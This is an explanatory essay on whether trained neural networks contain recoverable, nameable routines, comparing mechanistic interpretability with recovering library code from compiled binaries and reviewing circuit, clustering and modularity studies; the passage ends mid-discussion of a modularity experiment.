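# Do neural networks contain reusable, nameable routines that software could recover, as it recovers library code from compiled programs?

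## What would count as a reusable, nameable routine in a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes these numbers a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to a target, such as the next word of a text. The resulting system performs a task, but nobody has written down how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out the method from the numbers. Its practitioners often compare this to reverse engineering a compiled program, where an analyst has only the machine instructions and tries to recover something a person can read.

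Much of a typical compiled program is library code, which consists of standard routines that many programs share, such as those for sorting a list or copying a string. Tools recognise much of this code by matching it against signatures, which are stored patterns of known routines. This sometimes works even after inlining, in which the compiler copies a routine's body into the code that calls it. Once a tool has correctly named a block of instructions, analysts don't have to work out what the block does.

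In a neural network, a routine would be a sub-computation that has a describable job and that the network uses on more than one occasion. It is not settled whether trained networks contain such routines, but there is some reason to expect them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace much of their field to the hypothesis that networks can handle inputs that were not in their training data because they share computation between cases. That shared computation may not divide neatly into pieces, however. Determining whether networks contain routines first requires knowing what networks consist of.

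### Inside a transformer

A network's adjustable numbers are its weights, or parameters, which stay fixed after training. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from an input, so they vary with the input. For example, a neuron with two inputs and weights of 2 and −1 multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear rule. One common rule, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero. With the ReLU, inputs 3 and 4 give a total of 2 and an activation of 2, while inputs 1 and 4 give a total of −2 and an activation of 0.

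Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in a way that much of the field has adopted. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far, so a layer can erase earlier content only by adding its negative. A last matrix converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

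Two kinds of component read from and write to the stream. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. It computes a value vector at each position, v_j = W_V x_j, mixes these vectors in proportions A_ij to get r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i. The head sets the proportions by comparing a "query" vector at position i with a "key" vector at each position j, and a close match gives a large A_ij. It therefore computes where to take information from separately from what information to take. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a head could attend from "cabinet" back to "keys" and carry over the information that the subject is plural, which helps the model predict "are".

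An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. In the original design, it computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, with 512 inputs, 2,048 neurons in the middle and 512 outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. For example, a neuron that is active inside French text could add a vector that raises the scores of French words.

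Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons share the stream to pass information to later layers.

### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents some describable property of the input or output. The direction can be a single neuron, which is the simplest case, or a combination of many. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. A circuit is a small set of features and the weights connecting them, which together cause some behaviour. For example,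 one InceptionV1 neuron responds to cars because its incoming weights connect it to features for windows, which excite it from the top of its field of view, and features for wheels, which excite it from the bottom.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs, and no neuron is for cars alone. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it deliberately by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions, with h = Wx, and then recover them, with x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored more of them,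 at overlapping angles. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours, but the ReLU filters out small amounts of this noise and the neighbours are seldom active at the same time.

Superposition would make routines harder to isolate, because when directions overlap, the weights that serve one job also serve others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. How much superposition real networks contain is now in dispute. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread the evidence from InceptionV1, including its best-known example, a neuron that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. He blames faults in the architecture and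 weak tools. He reports that with ordinary architectural improvements and no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. The essay is informal, and he labels it a working hypothesis. The toy experiment still proves that superposition can happen, but it doesn't show how much of it a large model contains.

Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a network to see what the network can no longer do. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives a good worked example of a circuit. It comes from small transformers trained on Python code with most weights forced to zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models). One test task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond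 to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key to locate the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark closes the string.

To check this, the researchers ran two ablations. They first froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activation, and the model still performed the task. When they instead froze only the circuit's units, performance collapsed.

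### Olah's comparison with a compiled program

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, likened a network's weights to compiled assembly instructions and its neurons to registers or variables, which an analyst must label to keep track of what they hold. A year later Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), worked the likeness out further:

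| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah starts from the fact that a language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. The same is true of an operating system, but people can still understand one because its code is a finite description of its behaviour. To understand code, though, a reader has to know what its variables represent. The statement y = x + 5 is meaningless until one knows what x and y are. Someone reverse engineering a binary has to divide memory into variables and work out what each one represents. Olah thinks interpretability researchers have to do the same with activations, and he calls this arguably the central task of the field.

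He discusses routines only at the end of the note, in reply to people who regard modularity as the key to understanding networks. He agrees that modularity helps, but thinks reverse engineering is possible only if a network can be divided into understandable features. Modularity may then make it easier. He says that a program in the form of one giant function might be difficult to understand, but that a program whose memory did not break down into coherent variables would be "terrifying".

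This ranking seems right as far as it goes, since it is hard to see how anyone could name a routine without knowing its inputs and outputs. But "easier" is an important qualification at this scale. If every feature were named, each weight could be read as a statement about how one feature affects another, and the largest models would have hundreds of billions of these statements. Programmers cope with large programs because they do not read them at that level of detail. Olah's list of correspondences also has no entry for a function or a subroutine. Sharkey and colleagues find a related gap in the most popular methods for finding features, which break down the activations that enter and leave a network's mechanisms but do not describe the mechanisms themselves. They also do not think the architecture supplies the missing units, because neurons, attention heads and whole layers do not correspond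 to single functions.

Two leading groups have since turned away from seeking a complete account. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to more directly useful problems, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic. The search for routines is more modest than a full decomposition, because it could succeed for some parts of a network while the rest stayed opaque.

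### Four tests

The statement that a network contains a reusable, nameable routine that software could recover combines four claims, and some of them can be true while others are false.

Recurrence means that the network uses the same sub-computation on more than one occasion. A mechanism that only completes one memorised telephone number may be fully intelligible, but it is too specific to be a library routine.

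A part is separable if it still does its job when taken out of the network, and the rest of the network loses that job and little else. The two-way ablation of the quotation-mark circuit shows much of this, but it does not show that the network's other abilities survive the removal. The task uses only 9 of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main components and the rest of the network. The other 32 presumably do something else, so removing the circuit might harm some of those abilities.

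A name for part of a network holds only if a short description predicts what that part does on inputs that weren't used to choose the description. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts would fail this test, at least on the traditional reading of it, even if it fires often. Gao and colleagues checked the units in their circuit against the whole range of training text and found that some, but not all, kept a single meaning throughout.

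Recovery is automatic if software can find the part without a person first deciding what to look for. This is a demanding requirement. The OpenAI researchers used an algorithm to prune the model down to a circuit, but they had to give it one of 20 tasks they had written by hand, and then spent roughly a researcher-day interpreting each circuit they studied closely.

Their second example does better on some tests than on others. The task is to end a Python list with one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. In layer 2 of the model, an attention head picks up a signal from every opening bracket. Because it attends almost evenly to all tokens, it averages that signal over the whole text so far, and it writes the average to one channel of the residual stream. If the average exceeds a threshold, a head in layer 4 pushes the output towards the double bracket. Pruning isolates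 the mechanism on its own task, so it does well on separability. It is harder to name. "Measures how dense the opening brackets are" would be a better name than the obvious one, "counts nesting depth". The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model wrongly predicts a single bracket on a long nested list, and an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment can push it to a double bracket on a flat list. The researchers predicted both errors from the circuit before they produced them.

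The bracket circuit does even worse on automatic recovery. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the units that the simplified description leaves out add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues were optimistic that the quotation-mark circuit could be traced without any data from the task, but thought this would likely be difficult for the bracket circuit. These models are also easier cases than ordinary ones, because they were built to be legible, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Circuits from an ordinary "dense" model with the same training loss were roughly 16 times larger.

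### Kinds of recurrence

"Used more than once" covers several quite different situations, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

The least demanding criterion for reuse is that the same part of the network is used on many inputs. A curve detector, for example, responds to curves in many different photographs. Almost any part of a network that has learned something general meets this criterion.

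A transformer applies the same MLP and attention weights at every token position, much as a loop in a program runs the same instructions on each item of a list. If a quotation-mark detector works at both the third token and the three-hundredth, that reuse comes from the architecture rather than from training.

A network must learn reuse across tasks, where one component contributes to behaviours that a person would describe as different. The best-known candidate is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This operation could plausibly serve many purposes. This kind of reuse is probably the closest to what a programmer means by calling a function from several places.

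Across layers the opposite is true, because in the standard design each layer has its own weights. A network that needs the same operation in layers 2 and 3 must hold two copies, which training produces separately and whose weights may look quite different. The bracket-counting model contains a small example. Gao and colleagues found that a head in layer 3 implements essentially the same circuit as the averaging head in layer 2, and that a second layer-3 head passes along the earlier result. Deleting layer 3's contribution to the depth channel raised the model's average loss (a measure of prediction error) by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. The repeated operation therefore mostly amplifies a number the model already had, whereas a programmer who calls a function twice usually wants to apply it to something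 new.

To count fully as library code, a routine must also recur across separately trained models, since a signature is useful only if the same routine turns up in other programs. Olah and colleagues called this universality. They saw curve detectors in four image networks with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. They described this evidence as anecdotal. Shared behaviour can also hint at a shared mechanism. The long-list error that the OpenAI group predicted from its sparse model also appeared in dense models of similar ability, though two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

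Two networks could run exactly the same routine and have no weight in common. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating a transformer's residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This rules out the simplest kind of signature, a direct match on stored weights.

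## How do tools find library code in compiled programs, and what do networks lack?

A C programmer can copy a piece of text by calling strcpy, a function in C's standard library. The trace this call leaves for a reverse engineer to find depends on how the compiler and its companion program, the linker, handled it.

In the simplest case, a program calls a function in a library file stored elsewhere on the computer. When the program runs, the operating system normally needs the function's name to connect the call to the library, so the name stays readable in the binary. With static linking, the linker instead copies the library's compiled code into the program. Software companies usually strip out the names before release, but the instructions are the same in every program that uses that build of the library, apart from a few addresses.

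Inlining leaves much less, because the compiler optimises the inlined code together with the code around it. *Learning to Find Usages of Library Functions in Optimized Binaries* (Ahmed, Devanbu and Sawant, 2021) gives a real example, a line of code that uses strcpy to copy the text "/mgmt/" into memory. The compiled version writes three numbers to memory, 0x6d676d2f, 0x2f74 and 0, with no call or loop. The first two are the characters "/mgm" and "t/" as the processor stores them, and the zero marks the end of the text. A general strcpy has to keep copying until it reaches a zero, but here the text was fixed at compile time, so the compiler could drop that loop.

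### Boundaries, signatures and guessed names

A tool first has to divide the binary into functions. This is fairly easy for functions that the compiler has kept separate, because call instructions point to where they start. Most of these functions also begin and end with instructions that set up and release working memory. Ahmed and colleagues put the accuracy of the two leading tools, Ghidra and IDA Pro, at over 90 per cent. Neural networks also do this well. In *Recognizing Functions in Binaries with Neural Networks*, Shin, Song and Moazzezi (2015) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. These networks halved the error rate of the best earlier learned method on six of eight benchmarks.

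IDA then looks for library code with FLIRT, which has been part of the program since 1996, according to Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0*. Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* describes the method. A signature is the first 32 bytes of a function, with blanks for the bytes that differ from program to program, most of which are addresses of other functions. IDA checks at each byte of the binary whether a known function could start there. Many functions begin with the same bytes, so the signatures form a tree, and IDA needs only a few comparisons to check one position against a file that may hold more than 30,000 names.

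If two functions share their first 32 bytes, FLIRT compares a checksum of the bytes that follow, up to the next blank. In one library, tolower and toupper also have the same checksum, so FLIRT tells them apart by a single later byte. The functions strlwr and strupr, which convert whole strings to lower and upper case, match in every fixed byte and differ only in whether they call tolower or toupper. FLIRT therefore has to name the called function first and the caller on a second pass. The library also contains the same function under two names, remove and unlink. The code can't distinguish them, so the person who builds the signature file has to choose a name.

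Hex-Rays considered a wrong name worse than a missing one, and left out functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to something with a name. In a "Hello, world!" program with 58 library functions, FLIRT missed only one, which consisted of a single jump.

This method depends on knowing which compiler built the program. Different compilers turn the same library into different bytes, so each has its own signature file. IDA chooses the file based on the start-up code that the compiler adds to every program. The files also go out of date, so the company issues new ones whenever a compiler, language or library has a new release, according to Hex-Rays' *Overview*.

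Signatures cannot identify functions that exist in only one program. David, Alon and Yahav (2020), in *Neural Reverse Engineering of Stripped Binaries using Augmented Control Flow Graphs*, trained a model called NERO to suggest names for such functions, which otherwise have only labels like sub_401000. NERO represents each function as a graph in which each node is a run of instructions without jumps and each edge is a jump. One part of the model summarises the instructions in each node, another passes information between neighbouring nodes, and the last writes a name in pieces, such as "binary" and then "search".

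NERO guesses names based on resemblance, whereas a FLIRT match identifies a particular piece of code. Naming routines in a trained neural network would require similar guesses, at least at first, because there is no library to match the routines against.

Inlining can make these guesses worse. In *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications*, Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues (2025) retrained two other naming models and found that ordinary inlining slightly helped one and hurt the other. When they set the compiler to inline far more than usual, performance fell by 24 per cent for the first model and 76 per cent for the second.

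### FUNCRE and inlined library calls

To recognise inlined calls, IDA and Ghidra rely on pattern databases that people have to maintain by hand. Binary Ninja, a rival tool, can turn some inlined memory copies back into named calls, but its documentation lists strlen, strcat and memcmp as future additions. Inlined calls are hard to recognise because the compiler optimises a function together with the code around it, so the same function can take many forms. Ahmed and colleagues built FUNCRE to learn these forms from examples.

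Getting labelled examples was the hard part, because optimisation makes it nearly impossible to match lines of the output to lines of the source. The researchers therefore put a marker next to each library call before compiling. Most markers don't work, because the compiler deletes a variable that nothing uses, and a statement that prints the function's name can change the code around it. An assignment to a global array survives, because removing it might change what the program does. The researchers compiled each project with the markers in place and ran the result through Ghidra's decompiler, which translates machine code into something like C. Where Ghidra had recovered a call, they removed the marker. Each remaining marker gave the name and rough position of a call that Ghidra had missed.

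Of 10,000 active C projects on GitHub, 1,185 could be built automatically, and 459 of those yielded labelled files. FUNCRE is a language model with 125 million parameters. It first learned what decompiled code generally looks like from 1.2 billion tokens without markers, and then learned from the labelled files to name the missing call in a window of about 20 lines.

In the tests, a prediction counted as correct if it gave the right library function and the right surrounding function. When training and test files could come from the same projects, 64 per cent of FUNCRE's predictions were correct, and it found 46 per cent of the calls that Ghidra had missed. When the researchers held back whole projects for the test, 54 per cent of predictions were correct and the share of calls found hardly changed. Those averages include O3, an aggressive optimisation setting, where both figures were only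 38 per cent. Still, Ghidra and FUNCRE together had a better overall score than either Ghidra or IDA alone at every setting tested.

FUNCRE generally does badly on functions with fewer than about 50 training examples, but having many examples doesn't guarantee success. Its F-score, which combines the two percentages above into a number between 0 and 1, is over 0.8 for lseek, which has 90 examples, but close to zero for offsetof, which has 917, and max, which has 1,220. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that performance depends heavily on how varied a function's inlined code is. There may be nothing left of offsetof to recognise, because it computes a fixed number that the compiler can insert directly.

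FUNCRE also can't tell which lines belong to a call or what arguments the call had. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, add that FUNCRE's accuracy drops when the compiler has inlined several functions into the same region. They describe a later system, ERASE, that replaces redundant inlined copies with function calls. ERASE combines a language model with symbolic execution, which runs code on unknowns instead of actual values. It works only if the decompiler has traced the program's jumps and data correctly.

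### Carrying the method over to networks

Some people have considered using these methods on neural networks. Nanda's *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* records a conversation with Itay Yona, a reverse engineering expert. Florian Magin, who had worked on automated reverse engineering for three years, replied with a long comment.

Magin described the tools as searching a graph of the program for patterns and replacing each one with a larger node that stands for a concept, so that a complicated block of instructions becomes "strcpy". He thought this step might also work on networks, since they are graphs of computations too, with induction heads perhaps as the first example. He added that compilers typically save space by keeping functions separate instead of inlining them, and that networks most likely won't keep their routines separate in this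 way.

He is probably right about networks, but compilers inline a lot. Abusabha and colleagues traced how LLVM, one of the two main compiler systems for C, decides which calls to inline. It gives each call a score, which it calls the inline cost, and inlines the function if the score is below a threshold. The threshold is 250 at optimisation level O3, 50 for a small program and 5 for the smallest possible one. If a function is private to one file and only one call to it is left, the score starts at −15,000, so LLVM will nearly always inline it. Inlining can save space in that case, because the program no longer needs a separate copy of the function. In the average program they compiled, LLVM inlined about 33 per cent of functions at the ordinary optimisation levels, and 27 and 20 per cent at the two levels meant to save space.

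Jia, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *1-to-1 or 1-to-n?*, counted the functions in finished binaries that contain code from more than one source function. These usually made up 30 to 40 per cent of the total at O3, and over 70 per cent in one package of utilities when the linker could also inline across files. Their count excluded library functions, but FUNCRE's data include them. Of 724 popular library functions in the projects that Ahmed and colleagues targeted, compilers had inlined 365 at one optimisation level or another. The "/mgmt/" example even comes from a program compiled to minimise its size. Magin knew that inlining happens, since his own example was an inlined strcpy, but he underestimated how often.

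The correction makes the comparison with networks a little more encouraging, because tools recover part of what is in binaries even though binaries are less neatly divided than he suggested. In *N2NMatcher*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the same program from different compilers at different optimisation levels, all with inlining across files. Only 30 per cent of functions in one version had an exact counterpart in the other, while another 53 per cent overlapped with code in it. But some functions kept stable boundaries. The researchers trained a model to find these functions, then cut the binary into larger regions at those points and compared whole regions. A search for routines in networks might likewise do better with larger units than with the smallest ones.

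Nanda proposes something closer to signature matching. A researcher would train the simplest toy model that produces a chosen behaviour and still resembles the real network. After working out how the toy model produces the behaviour, the researcher would extract patterns that could serve as a fingerprint and scan the real network for them. Nanda would treat a match only as suggestive evidence.

The idea fits how Yona navigates a large binary. Image decompression code does a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is rare in most other code. If a block of code does this and the program's image-handling code calls it, the block very likely decompresses images, although the call alone would be weak evidence.

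Nanda's plan resembles FUNCRE's, with training in place of compiling, but it is much harder to know what to scan for. A researcher who compiles a call to strcpy knows in advance what the output contains, but one who trains a toy model to copy text knows only the task, and somebody has to work out the model's method before anyone can scan a large network for it. The large network may also do the same task in another way. Because rotating the residual stream changes the weights, the fingerprint would have to describe something other than the weights, such as which tokens an attention head attends to.

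### What a trained network lacks

A call instruction shows where a routine starts, and a tool that collects all the calls can find every place that uses it. Transformers have no equivalent. In the standard design, each layer runs once, in a fixed order, whatever the input is. The input affects which positions an attention head reads from, but not which weights run. Better tools can't find calls that aren't there, although a different architecture could include them. The search for routines could still succeed without them, because FUNCRE can name some inlined code, which has no call instructions either.

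Calling conventions are rules about where a function finds its inputs and leaves its result, for example in particular registers. They let a tool identify the inputs and outputs of a function that it can't name. In a transformer everything passes through the residual stream, but training determines what each direction in the stream means, and another model will use other directions. According to Nanda, Yona regarded this as a big difference between the two fields. Software mostly represents its inputs in standard ways, while finding a network's representations takes a lot of work. Within one model this is a practical problem, since the directions stay fixed after training and researchers can look for them. The problem is more fundamental between models because nothing in the weights fixes a common set of directions, so researchers have to line the models up first, for instance by comparing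 their activations on the same inputs.

FLIRT also needs a known compiler, which normally turns the same library code into the same bytes each time. Training a network starts from random weights, and a different random start produces different final weights even with identical code and data. So even a complete record of how a company trained a network would not supply a signature to look up. This obstacle is mostly practical, because researchers can train many networks and search for what they have in common. But training a large model costs far more than compiling a program, and the networks may have little in common.

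A byte of machine code either matches a signature or doesn't, but a network's weights vary continuously, so any match between them is a matter of degree. This is a minor problem, since many learned tools for comparing binaries already turn code into vectors and apply a threshold to their similarity. The bigger problem is that a network's pieces are hard to separate. An analyst can run a program and see which instructions it executed, whereas in an ordinary transformer most of the weights take part in processing every input, and superposition may give a single weight several roles. Gao and colleagues trained sparse transformers whose pieces were easier to separate, which suggests that the difficulty depends partly on how a network is trained.

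The most serious thing networks lack is source code. Developers could train FUNCRE because they could make new labels by compiling more projects, and each label was correct because a programmer had called that function in the source. Researchers can partly reproduce this by compiling a program directly into a transformer's weights, which gives them a network with known contents, though it may not look much like a trained one. A trained network never had source code. Unlike an inlined strcpy, which was once a separate function, a sub-computation in a language model may never have been separate from its surroundings. Researchers also have no record to check its name against, so they have to test the name by experiment.

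## Do trained networks have visible boundaries between parts?

A trained network could have boundaries in its weights, even though it has no call instructions to mark where each part begins. If two groups of neurons do separate jobs, connections may be strong within each group and weak between them. Software could then find the groups from the weights alone, and people could work out their jobs afterwards.

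### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such groups by treating a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, sorts the neurons into k clusters. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how cleanly the clusters separate:

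n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave cluster Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total strength of all links attached to the cluster's neurons, counting links inside the cluster twice. Dividing the n-cut by k gives roughly the share of a typical cluster's link strength that crosses its boundary. A share of zero would mean the clusters were separate networks.

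Any network with a few large weights will look somewhat clustered, even if those weights are in random places, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer, 50 or 100 times per network, and clustered the shuffled versions. The table below converts some of their results, all for 12 clusters, into shares. The first seven rows are averages over five networks. The researchers had pruned (removed) 90 per cent of the weights in these networks late in training. Dropout is a training method that switches off random neurons at each step.

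| Network and training images | Share crossing boundaries, trained | Same, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Fully connected with dropout, MNIST | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Fully connected, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 72.4% | 75.3% |
| Fully connected with dropout, Fashion-MNIST | 67.6% | 76.1% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 87.2% | 83.6% |
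| VGG, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 67.8% | 30.0% |
| VGG with dropout, CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 66.5% |
| VGG-16, large photographs (ImageNet) | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Every fully connected network in the table had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled versions. The small convolutional networks never did, and the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout were far less clustered than their shuffled versions. The ImageNet networks passed the test, but ResNet-50 did so by only half a percentage point. That difference is statistically clear because ResNet-50's shuffled versions hardly differ from one another, but it is too small to suggest much of a boundary. Inception-V3 has the lowest share, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture, so its design probably explains the result more than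 its training does.

An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout, only one was more clustered than all 320 of its shuffled versions, and five were less clustered than all of theirs.

The clusters have some functional importance. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the researchers switched off the part of a cluster that lay in one layer, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off the same number of random neurons in that layer. For some parts, the drop was clearly larger than for any of 100 random sets. But this shows only that the network needs those neurons, and the researchers admit that their paper offers "almost no understanding of the specific function" of its modules.

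### Why clusters need not match functions

If clusters form because different parts of a network do different jobs, tasks that split into independent parts should produce more clustering. Filan and colleagues tested this with images of two digits side by side. Some networks had to name pairs of identical digits. Others had to give the last digit of the sum of two unrelated digits, so they could usefully process each half of the image separately. Relative to their shuffled versions, the adding networks were more clustered than the naming networks, as the researchers expected. But networks that learned both to read digits and to count vertical lines were less clustered than networks that only counted lines, which counts against the idea.

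A third experiment suggests that clusters can depend largely on how training starts. The researchers assigned neurons to ten random groups before training and strengthened the initial links within each group. After ordinary training on MNIST and pruning, 48 per cent of link strength crossed cluster boundaries, compared with 74 per cent without the strengthened links, and accuracy was just as good. Two networks can therefore do the same task equally well with very different clusters.

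Weights also don't fully show what passes between neurons. For example, a strong connection carries very little if the neuron feeding it is almost always silent. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, instead grouped neurons by what they did while the network was running. Using 249 small networks trained on MNIST, they compared upstream measures of similarity, based on whether two neurons respond to the same changes in the input, with downstream measures, based on whether the neurons have similar effects on the output.

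Upstream measures, which compare what neurons respond to, can easily disagree with downstream measures, which compare how neurons affect the output. For example, two neurons might both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, but one might raise the score for 9 while the other lowers the score for 4. Upstream measures would group them together, but downstream measures might not. Lange and colleagues tried four measures of each type and expected all eight to be broadly consistent. Measures of the same type mostly agreed on which neurons belonged together, but measures of different types agreed little.

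This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify routines by clustering neurons, because neurons that share only their inputs or only their effects form at best half of a routine. But the results come from one simple task, and Lange and colleagues say it is not obvious that MNIST has a meaningful modular solution.

They also found that dropout sharply raised their own modularity scores, but mainly by making neurons within a cluster near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that training had switched off. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clustered. If so, the clearest clusters in the table partly reflect duplicated neurons.

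### Modules in language models

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, applied activity-based clustering to three Qwen2.5 language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They recorded each neuron's average activity on each text in a large set. Their algorithm sorts the neurons and texts together into K groups, each matching a set of neurons with a set of texts. It moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever group most improves a score, which is high when neurons are very active on their own group's texts and no group is tiny.

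The groups correspond to recognisable subjects. With 10 groups, one covers algorithmic programming, and with 20 it splits into more specialised groups such as debugging and systems programming. The researchers named the groups from a language model's summaries of the texts that activated them most. With 15 groups in the largest model, a simple classifier given only each group's average activity correctly identified which of seven categories a text belonged to 82 per cent of the time.

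These modules are much broader than routines. "Programming" is a subject that presumably draws on hundreds of smaller operations, and averaging over a text hides when each operation happens. The boundaries are also partly a product of the method. Yu and colleagues chose K themselves and required every neuron to belong to exactly one group, so the algorithm would return K modules from any model. The classifier's success is weak evidence that the algorithm put the boundaries in the right places, because groups from k-means, a much older clustering method, reached 79 per cent. The main experiments measure activity but don't remove a module to see what the model can no longer do.

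### Functions on rotated axes

All of these methods assume that a boundary, if there is one, runs between neurons. But a feature can be a combination of neurons, and so can the part of a network's activity that serves a particular function. Suppose that function A needs a number a, function B needs a number b, and the network stores them in two neurons like this:

n₁ = (a + b)/2 and n₂ = (a − b)/2

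Function A recovers its number by adding the two neurons' values (n₁ + n₂ = a), and function B by subtracting the second from the first (n₁ − n₂ = b). If a is 6 and b is 2, the neurons hold 4 and 2. Removing the first neuron (setting it to zero) leaves 0 and 2, so A gets 2 instead of 6 and B gets −2 instead of 2. Removing the second leaves 4 and 0, so both functions get 4. Either removal harms both functions, so someone who tested only individual neurons would conclude that A and B were inseparable.

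The directions that hold a and b are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. To remove only a, one can rotate to the axes of a and b, set a to zero, keep b at 2, and rotate back. The neurons then hold 1 and −1, so function A gets 0 and function B still gets 2.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, built a test around this possibility. They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

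Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first two blocks should serve functions A and B, and the third holds everything else. The three levels of modularity differ in what Q can do. At the unit level, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each neuron goes into one block. At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the space, as in the example. At the linear level, Q can also stretch and shear the space within limits, which allows for functions whose directions are not at right angles. For instance, if n₁ held a + b and n₂ held b alone, no rotation would separate the two functions perfectly, but a shear would.

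To find out whether the blocks really serve different functions, the researchers set one to zero at every time step, multiply by the inverse of Q to return to ordinary activations, and let the network continue. They are looking for a double dissociation, in which removing block A harms only function A and removing block B harms only function B. They score it with the double-dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0)

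Each Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in accuracy on the task a removal should harm, and each Δᶜᵒˡ is the drop on the task it should spare. The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended one, or zero if the difference is negative.

In one experiment, recurrent networks with 256 neurons received noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a signal that determined which to report. They were right about 87 per cent of the time on both. With Q at the linear level, removing the motion block cut accuracy on motion by 36.4 percentage points and on colour by 3.6. Removing the colour block cut accuracy on colour by 31.4 points and on motion by 2.6. The index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Although the scale runs to 1, the highest score one could reasonably expect here is about 0.37, because a network that guesses between two answers is still right half the time. At the unit and orthogonal levels,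 the index was close to zero.

The main results come from recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared pointing away from a stimulus with reporting the stronger of two stimuli, two tasks with no obvious computation in common. Earlier researchers had found that groups of specialised neurons formed when the activation function was softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, but not when it was tanh, which limits activations to between −1 and 1.

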